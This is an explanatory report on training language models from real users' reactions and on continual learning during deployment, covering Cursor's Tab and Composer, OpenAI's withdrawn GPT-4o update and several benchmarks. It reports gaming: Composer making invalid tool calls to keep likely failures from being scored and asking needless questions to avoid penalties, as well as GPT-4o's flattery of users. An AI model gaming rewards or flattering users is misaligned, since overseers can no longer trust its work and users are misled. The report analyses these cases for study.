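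OpenAI took two months to train the second agent from scratch, so restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months instead of ten. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. Surgery also meant they always had a strong agent for testing new ideas.

However, the repeatedly altered agent levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch, and some surgeries failed. A member of the team who posts online as suchenzang recalled that the model became unstable in the weeks before the match against OG, and that the team suspected that newly added actions were the cause. The team had to return to an earlier saved version, so the agent lost its learned method of swapping items.

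### Learning from accepted suggestions

OpenAI Five learned from self-play, so players' opinions of the agent had no effect on its training. Cursor, however, trains its Tab model on users' reactions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject each suggestion they see, so Cursor gets scores without paying anyone to judge.

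The reward also has to teach the model when to show nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model gets the most reward by showing the first and withholding the second. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

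Cursor releases a version of its model, records which suggestions users accept, updates the weights from those records and releases the result. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model this process produced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These figures suggest that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding unwanted suggestions rather than from writing better code, though this still helps programmers who find such suggestions distracting.

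Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. It then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count how many of the accepted characters programmers kept. Cursor's adjustment for size may guard against the same problem.

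### Why the cycles have to be short

The policy gradient is an average over the current model's own attempts. In a simulator, a developer can generate new attempts after every update. But to collect live users' reactions to the updated model, a developer has to deploy it first.

If each update uses one batch of user reactions to the current version, a company that ships every two hours can make 12 updates a day, while one that ships monthly can make 12 a year. The second company could make many updates from one month's data, but the later ones would rely on reactions to an earlier version of the model. Short cycles also require heavy traffic. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, whereas a product with a thousand users might need weeks to collect a useful batch.

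In small experiments on the early training of OpenAI Five, data about eight versions old slowed learning significantly, even though eight versions was only a few minutes of play. A finished language model probably changes less from one update to the next, so the same lag may do less harm.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an attempt to reproduce Tab's method, points out that live use also rules out GRPO in its usual form. Each request produces one suggestion and one reaction, so there is no group of attempts to compare. RLinf's developers instead used PPO without a critic, which makes the updates noisier. They also had too few live users, so a judging model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-weight model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. The method evidently raises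 whatever score it is given, but this experiment can't confirm that programmers would like the suggestions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They say that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real users avoids the errors that a model of the user would introduce.

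Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version on its test suites, including its benchmark CursorBench, and ships it if there are no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours, so all or nearly all of the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

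Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

The first two changes are small, and users' reactions are noisy. If 70% of edits stayed in the code before the update, a 2.28% rise would bring the share to 71.6%. Each group would need about 6,500 edits for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Detecting an improvement a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many edits, which helps to explain why each cycle needs so much data.

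Longer tasks will make short update cycles harder to maintain. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before a user returns. If a user reviews a task eight hours after it began, Cursor may already have replaced the version that started it. Users will also react less often, although each reaction will be more informative because they can judge a finished result.

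### Reward hacking by a released model

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from being scored.

This can happen even though a discarded example produces no update, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. When training makes ordinary failures less likely, some of their probability can move to the broken call. Cursor removed the loophole by treating broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company found the loophole.

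In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary questions. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

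Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, but in that case Cursor wanted the model to hold back. The same incentive can cause trouble in an agent, because someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants the bug fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are more likely in live training, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and processes reactions. But they think the hacks are also easier to catch, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done, while cheating in a simulation only produces a higher score. This argument is persuasive for broken code and needless questions, but less so for behaviour that users enjoy even though it is bad for them.

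### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings had probably increased the flattery further by favouring agreeable answers.

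Giving users' ratings more weight can change which answer gets the higher total reward, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.675. If they make up half, the flattering answer does, at 0.75 to 0.70.

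The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. An A/B test that measures approval is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because flattery can raise approval.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

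### How often developers release new versions

OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training after pretraining. It has since released new numbered models every few months or faster. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, and GPT-5.6 became widely available 11 weeks later, on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's initial release.

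SpaceXAI has moved faster, releasing Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and Grok 4.6 five weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that one of the main improvements in Grok 4.6 was training the previous model for longer. For Grok 4.7, Cursor and SpaceXAI switched to a new, larger base model. Their choice resembles OpenAI's in Dota 2, where continuing to train the old agent saved time, but training a new one from scratch eventually produced a stronger agent.

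User data also went into training these models. Cursor says that Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with code and with agents. This data went into a large, named release rather than a cycle of a few hours. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so the company that developed the short cycles now belongs to a developer of leading general-purpose models.

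In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 based on usage and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). This is weak evidence because the source is a retailer's blog and describes a plan. Even a weekly schedule would be more than 30 times slower than Composer's.

Behdin and colleagues say that most language-model providers, unlike Cursor with Tab, train on fixed datasets and release models every few months. Their description closely follows Cursor's own from 2025, so it is not independent evidence about practice in late 2026. Of the developers discussed here, only Cursor reports updates within a day, but others, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, may also do this without it being widely known.

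*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that even Cursor ran the reinforcement learning for Composer 2 and 2.5 in simulation, and released each as a named model. Training on users' reactions can refine such a model, but only once it is good enough for people to use.

Updating a model after release counts as an adopted method because OpenAI and Cursor have both used reactions from users to train models they shipped. The evidence for updating several times a day comes from one company.

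### Testing each new version

Every update produces new weights, so tests of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure lists the checks it used at the time:

- automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality
- conversations with experienced staff, to catch faults that the automatic tests miss
- safety tests that could block a release, mostly concerned with malicious users
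- for potentially frontier models, tests for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and deliberate attempts by internal and outside testers to provoke bad behaviour
- an A/B test with a small number of users

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

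A developer can't do all of this within five hours. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring after launch to be sure that GPT-4o had a problem, and Cursor could ship nine versions of Composer in that time. Cursor relies on automatic tests before each release and monitoring afterwards. This may be reasonable when each change is small and a bad version is easy to replace, but it means users encounter some faults before the developer does.

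Small declines can also add up across updates. Suppose each update makes a model 0.2 points worse on some measure, and the developer's test can only detect drops of 2 points or more. Every version passes when compared with the one before, but after ten updates the model is 2 points worse. Comparing new versions with a fixed old one would reveal the decline. OpenAI did something similar in Dota 2, where it rated its agent throughout training against a fixed pool of reference agents.

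Some unwanted habits last through several releases. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other creatures unusually often, and the habit became noticeable in testing of GPT-5.5. The company traced it to rewards for a "Nerdy" personality and found that it had spread beyond that personality in later training.

Training on data from a live product can also make test scores unreliable. Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch results for Grok 4.5 because a copy of Cursor's own codebase had accidentally entered the training data, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. The model might have scored well by remembering that code rather than by solving the problems. A developer that keeps training on its users' work has to check repeatedly for such overlaps or write new tests.

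Developers can also test the learning procedure instead of every version it produces. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft did this for a system that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Its designers, who wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", ran extensive experiments before introducing it everywhere. The system then brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. But a completed ride is a much narrower outcome than a good answer, and a language model has many more unforeseen ways to earn a reward. Testing Composer's learning procedure in advance would have caught the broken tool calls only if the trial had run long enough for Composer to learn to make them.

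## Learning while deployed

Cursor trains its model on its users' pooled reactions and releases the improved version to everyone. This works for lessons that apply to all users, but it can't teach a coding agent that one company's tests fail unless a certain database is running, because no other customer needs to know that. An agent that works at that company for months has to retain such lessons from its own work. The game-playing agents were frozen while they competed and did not need to learn this way.

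### Three places to keep experience

Suppose an agent wastes an hour before discovering that it must start the database before running the tests. If the record of that session stays in its context, the model can read it during the next task. The agent can also write the lesson in a store outside the model and look it up later. Or training can change the weights so that the model starts the database without a reminder.

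Information in the context takes effect immediately and needs no training, but space is limited, and every extra token uses memory and computation. An agent can store any number of notes, but each one helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment. Lessons in the weights take up no space in the context, but changing the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others.

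Shipped products use context and notes to keep what they learn about a particular user. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* says that Claude remembers facts about a user by storing chat information in a separate database, while its weights stay frozen. The early 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, and the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session. Google lets customers tune its Gemini models with an adapter, a small set of weights added alongside the frozen ones, but the customer has to request that training.

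The essay also states that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use. As of June 2026, Patel had seen no product that learned different things for different users this way, and in July *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) still described agents' weights as fixed at deployment. These accounts don't rule out a later release or private use. On this evidence, learning through context and notes counts as adopted. Cursor's pooled updates also put lessons from use into the weights of a shipped product, but updating weights separately for each user or agent counts as research only.

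### How much agents gain from context and notes

An agent that does well on its twentieth task may have been just as good on its first. To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience. They then calculated

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where each r is an average reward and r_max is the highest possible. A system that earns 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

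The tasks cover six areas, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, and each has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working in it. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and earns more for using fewer. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

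The table groups some of the results by model. "Full history" keeps everything in context, and with "notepad" the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compact their history as it grows.

| Model | System | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
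| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Only Mem0 matched the simple method of keeping the full history. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong, and memory systems sometimes preserved outdated beliefs or recorded a coincidence as a rule. No system learned much on a set of medical studies. The benchmark somewhat favours keeping the full history, because its sequences contain only tens of problems and discarding information helps little when there is still room for it. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

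Notes can work well when the feedback is good. Tablan and colleagues tested an agent that handles bank customers' requests and can search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote one "when this happens, do that" rule, which it could look up later. It went through the same 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large's average success rate was 1.6 times as high as without notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as high when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

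Because the tasks repeat, an agent that has received corrections can succeed by looking up the earlier answer. This is useful in a bank, where customers keep making the same requests, but success on repeated tasks is weaker evidence that notes help with new ones. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. Their most interesting result may be that one model's notes can help another. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral Large's.

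### Context and weight updates compared

In November 2026, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared context with weight updates on tasks that did not repeat. They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 faults in xarray, a Python library
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications
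- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database

The agent went through the tasks in each environment in five random orders. It first made 16 attempts at each task in parallel, and only these counted towards its score. It learned from the task afterwards, so the score could reflect lessons from earlier tasks but not from the task itself. The agent then made one or two more rounds of 16 attempts to gain experience. It saw no worked solutions, only feedback such as the number of tests it had passed.

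The agent used context by rereading transcripts of its own earlier attempts, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The best rule for choosing transcripts kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more once the limit was reached. To use weights instead, the researchers trained an adapter with either GRPO or self-distillation, in which a model learns to respond as it would if it had extra information in its context. The table shows average success rates.

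| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same policy with self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
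| Same policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context raised the average by 20.6 points and GRPO alone by 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised it another 2.2 points. The combination beat context alone in four of the five orders, but more than half of the total difference came from one order, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that weight updates help. Other results strengthen that evidence. GRPO raised the average under all four context policies that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments, each tested in a single order.

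Self-distillation may have done worse partly because it took only three training steps per task, compared with eight for GRPO. However, it had 48 attempts to learn from, while GRPO had 32.

The researchers also tested the components of some finished agents separately. They retested one agent, trained with GRPO and a different context policy, on the xarray tasks it had already seen. It solved 43.8% of them with both its adapter and its transcripts, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the transcripts alone. The adapter therefore held something the transcripts didn't supply, though some of it may have been memory of those particular tasks. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model.

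Even the agent that learned only from context could choose its best attempt from 16, each made in a fresh copy of the environment. A real job wouldn't offer those conditions. For example, an agent that sends a customer the wrong invoice can't reset the situation and try again.

### Why context made the agent skip checks

With transcripts in its context, the agent stopped looking up what it had already found out. In AppWorld, its searches of the documentation fell almost to zero and its success rate rose, because the applications worked the same way in every task. But it also skipped checks on things that differed between tasks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first.

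Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent applied a sensible shortcut too broadly. A transcript in which the agent goes straight to the solution is a good guide to how the applications work, but it can't show whether the answer to the current task is right. The transcript doesn't mark which parts are reusable, so the agent may copy the whole pattern.

One AppWorld task asked the agent to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people, including the one who had paid. An agent that used only context found the three others, requested $31.25 from each and submitted without checking. With GRPO added, an agent calculated $119 / 4 = $29.75, read back its three requests and then submitted. Across 16 attempts at this task, the method with GRPO succeeded every time and context alone succeeded 10 times.

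GRPO can correct the habit because it trains the model with the transcripts in its context and rewards only what works on the current task. On the database tasks, the agents with and without GRPO both ran fewer queries at first, but the agent with GRPO later returned almost to its original rate. It still made few unnecessary searches in the other environments.

This explanation fits the behaviour, but Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they have not shown that the checks caused the higher success rate. In one database example, agents that ran queries first failed in all 16 attempts, and so did agents that didn't, because the grader expected the rows in an order the task never specified. Forcing some agents to check their work and preventing others from doing so would be a better test.

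### Self-distillation

GRPO needs a score and several attempts to compare, and a deployed agent often has neither. Self-distillation needs only a model that does better with some extra text in its context. The teacher is a copy of the model with that text in its context, and the student is a copy without it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student is about to choose its first action. It gives "run the tests" a probability of 80% and "start the database" 20%. The teacher has read the note about the database and gives them 10% and 90%. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

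D = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for each action and q is the teacher's. Here D = 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36. If training raises the student's probability of starting the database to 70%, D falls to 0.15. It reaches zero when the student acts without the note exactly as the teacher acts with it. A language model makes this comparison at every token, so one attempt supplies thousands of corrections, where GRPO would give it a single score.

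Training usually compares the student and the teacher on text the student wrote, which keeps it on-policy. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* notes that once the student has made a serious mistake, the rest of its text follows from that mistake, so the teacher's feedback on the later tokens is of little use. One proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

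The student also learns whatever the teacher does with the extra text, including bad habits. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that self-distillation made their agent query the database less, and that context alone had a similar effect. They suspect the student learned shortcuts from the teacher, but they have not tested this.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) built self-distillation into a cycle for deployed models. The model works in the user's environment, and the developer receives only a record of what happened. The model reads these records one by one and writes down general lessons, such as a likely rule of the game. For training, the student sees the beginning of a recorded session and writes the next response, while the teacher sees the same beginning plus the lessons. The developer sends the updated model back to the user, and the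 cycle repeats. The method requires no reward and no access to the user's systems.

The researchers tested this on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The table shows the share of puzzles the models solved with the extra text in context, and then without it after training.

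| Model and puzzle | Extra text | In context | After training, without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban (7.5% at first) | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban (7.5% at first) | Lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake (7.3% at first) | Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake (7.3% at first) | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

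Training on the lessons worked even better than reading them, and a second cycle brought further gains. Raw records helped much less than lessons. In the Apple experiment, however, raw transcripts more than doubled success in two environments. The difference may be that those transcripts came with a grader's verdict and that the best policy kept only successful ones. The small model did better with its own lessons than with a larger model's, whereas the bank agents could use each other's notes.

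These results show that the cycle works, but only on very simple problems. The Frozen Lake grid had just nine squares, yet each round of training used at least 1,280 games, far more than a person would need.

### Titans and Hope

Self-distillation is a separate training stage that follows the work. Two designs from Google Research change some of a model's weights while it reads. Titans adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. As the text goes by, the model turns it into pairs of keys and values, which are lists of numbers, and the memory network M learns to produce each value v from its key k. In simplified form, the update is

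M ← (1 − α) · M − η · ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

where η is the step size and α sets how quickly old memories fade. The full version also carries over part of the previous change.

With a single weight that starts at 0, a key of 1, a value of 10, η = 0.1 and no fading, the first encounter moves the weight to 2. The second moves it only to 3.6, because the memory's error has fallen from 10 to 8. Surprising information therefore changes the memory most. To recall something, the model gives the network a key and reads its output. The memory stays the same size however much the model reads, while ordinary context takes up more space with every token.

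Hope extends the idea to most of the model. Its blocks of weights update at different rates, so the fast ones can learn new information while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, researchers put such blocks into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. An ordinary model largely lost the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of blocks, the model did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language.

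*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that fine-tuned versions of Titans and Hope answered more than 90% of questions about facts scattered through very long texts, of 1 million tokens for Titans and 10 million for Hope. But the largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest model trained with Hope from scratch had 1.3 billion. These experiments mostly tested memory of one long text. To learn on the job, a product would also have to save the changed weights between sessions and use them to do later work better.

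Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The tests of Hope did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Hope, also doubted that it would be enough.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the oldest obstacle to learning in the weights. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A network stores its skills in shared weights, so a change made for one skill affects others. Suppose a single weight w serves two tasks, with an error of (w − 1)² on the first and (w − 3)² on the second. Mastering the first task sets w to 1. Training only on the second then moves w to 3, which raises the error on the first from 0 to 4. Larger networks have more capacity to store skills separately, but ordinary training doesn't ensure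 that they do.

Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by training an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. On-policy training also seems to help. When Dong and colleagues trained the student on text it wrote itself, its score on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to the original, but the score clearly fell when they used text written by the teacher.

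Freezing a model's weights doesn't prevent forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. One of them, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. It improved financial accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared after the biology stage, presumably because the new instructions displaced the old ones. Only a form of self-distillation left the model at or above its original level on all three tasks.

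A deployed model sometimes has to replace outdated facts, too. The same study tested the methods on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Self-distillation was slow to update them, probably because it pulled the model towards its own earlier answers. GRPO updated them best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A company's agent needs to keep its general skills while forgetting last month's prices, but none of the eight methods was best at both.

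The agent also has to decide how widely a lesson applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's comments into three groups. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. A preference, such as a request for an analogy about kitchens, becomes optional guidance for similar cases. An unrelated request, such as one for a poem, has no effect on training. The researchers train separate adapters for the defaults and the optional guidance so that one user's taste doesn't become a general rule.

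### Little data from each user

A new employee may learn a great deal from a week of work, but a week provides few examples by the standards of model training. Cursor can pool the reactions of everyone who uses its Tab model because the model learns the same thing from all of them. An agent working for one company, by contrast, might handle only a few hundred tasks in a month, all different.

Models need far fewer examples to learn in context than in training. Patel illustrates one reason with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It stores about 35 million times as many bits for each token in its context as its weights hold for each token of training data. For each token in context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, or 2.6 million bits. Its 70 billion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.12 trillion bits, or 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on.

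The arithmetic is right, but it compares storage space, not knowledge. The intermediate results for a token are bulky and mostly redundant, and many tokens of training text repeat information found in others. The calculation is more useful for showing how much memory context needs. At 320 kilobytes per token, about 430,000 tokens use as much memory as the model's weights. Newer designs store context more compactly, but the memory needed still grows with every token, so an agent can't keep everything it ever reads.

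### Separate weights for each user

A company that serves a language model saves money by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights. If every user has different weights, the company has to store them all and loses much of that saving. A full copy of Llama 3 70B takes 140 gigabytes, so copies for 1,000 customers would take 140 terabytes. Adapters are far smaller. Transformer compares the size of one to that of a short phone video, but doubts that adapters can hold large changes in skill.

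Titans would need a separate memory network for each user or session, and Hope could need a separate copy of nearly the whole model. Both require extra computation to process input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates shared by many users, followed by custom models for large organisations. A company that pays an engineer more than $200,000 a year might well pay for a model that has learned the company's code and procedures.

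### Practice in a simulation of the job

To get around the shortage of data, Patel proposes that the model build a simulation of its job and practise there. After a week at a company, an agent might write a working imitation of the company's order system, with simulated customers, and try thousands of ways to handle a complaint. It would then train its weights on whatever worked. Patel calls this "dreaming" and thinks it could become another way to turn computation into skill, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

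The proposal resembles EfficientZero's imagined Atari games and AlphaProof's practice on variants of a problem. But a game's next screen is much easier to predict than an angry customer's reply, and AlphaProof had an exact checker for its proofs. If the simulated customers accept every apology, the agent will learn to apologise and never offer a refund, and more practice will strengthen the habit. Patel acknowledges that this risk makes the proposal speculative. It seems most promising where the agent can copy the real system closely, as it can with software.

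Patel also describes how dreaming and self-distillation might fit together by the end of 2027. An agent would work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, training would write the week's lessons into the base model, which other users share. GPT-4o's sycophantic update is a reason for caution, since users also approved of answers that flattered them. Lessons from one company might also be confidential or useless to others.

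### Whether agents need to learn in their weights

Some researchers expect context to be enough for models to learn while deployed. If a new employee becomes useful after six months, a model with those six months in its context might too, and context windows have grown to a million tokens or more. Reinforcement learning is also making models better at learning within a session. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that scaling existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes the weaker claim that models would transform society even without the ability to learn while deployed.

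Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. They call a problem continual if the best possible agent for it keeps learning forever. An agent should keep learning if the world is too complex for it to find a policy that is best in every situation, and if it still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. The world will also change around the agent as customers' needs shift, managers set new goals, and unfamiliar cases arrive. The agent's own actions change the world too, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes.

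In one experiment, an agent balances a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy fixed after training eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. A language model that could read a record of the last hour might also notice the rust and adjust.

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued learning, wherever the lessons are kept. They accept that context can serve as a form of continual learning, but leave open whether a limited context window can support enough exploration and credit assignment. Their argument is therefore compatible with keeping a model's weights frozen.

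The argument for updating weights during deployment depends on context and notes leaving something out. Patel argues that they can't pass on skill, just as a beginner on the saxophone can't teach another beginner by handing over notes on what went wrong. On this view, people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, which a model would still lack even if it could recall every word of every meeting. Patel also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse with contexts longer than those they trained on. If so, a model may not use six months of work well even if all of it fits in the context window.

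Experiments so far favour trying context first, since it gave by far the largest gain in the Apple comparison. But they also show that the context fills up. When Mirtaheri and colleagues kept recent attempts, including failures, by the end the context held transcripts from an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier xarray tasks. At that rate, a million tokens would hold about 84 tasks. Dong and colleagues found that adding lessons to the context eventually stopped helping, and that moving them into the weights allowed further improvement.

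None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble months of work. The longest sequence in the Apple study's main comparison had 44 tasks, and Continual Learning Bench's sequences were also short. The advantage of storing experience in weights should appear once an agent has more experience than its context can hold, and these experiments provide little evidence about that stage.

### Testing a model that changes in use

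Developers can test each new version of a model before they release it, but if the model's weights change while it is deployed, users may get versions that nobody has tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might then no longer be valid, as Transformer reported.

Users could also deliberately train the model to misbehave. Today, someone who persuades a chatbot to say something hateful affects one conversation. If the chatbot learned from that conversation, the effect could last and could reach anyone else using the same weights. Learning could also cause harm by accident. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model that reliably refuses harmful requests at release but later learns to classify some of them differently. The model would still have its rule against causing harm but would no longer apply it to those requests.

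Keeping separate weights for each customer multiplies the testing work. If 1,000 copies update every night, the developer has 1,000 new versions to test each morning. If one of them has learned something dangerous, a random sample of 100 copies has only a 10% chance of including it.

A frozen model with a growing store of notes also behaves differently from the one the developer tested. Transcripts from any of the other three environments made the Apple agents worse at AppWorld. Notes are easier to inspect than weight changes, though. A person can read a rule about refunds and delete it, but nobody can yet read a change to millions of weights with the same confidence.

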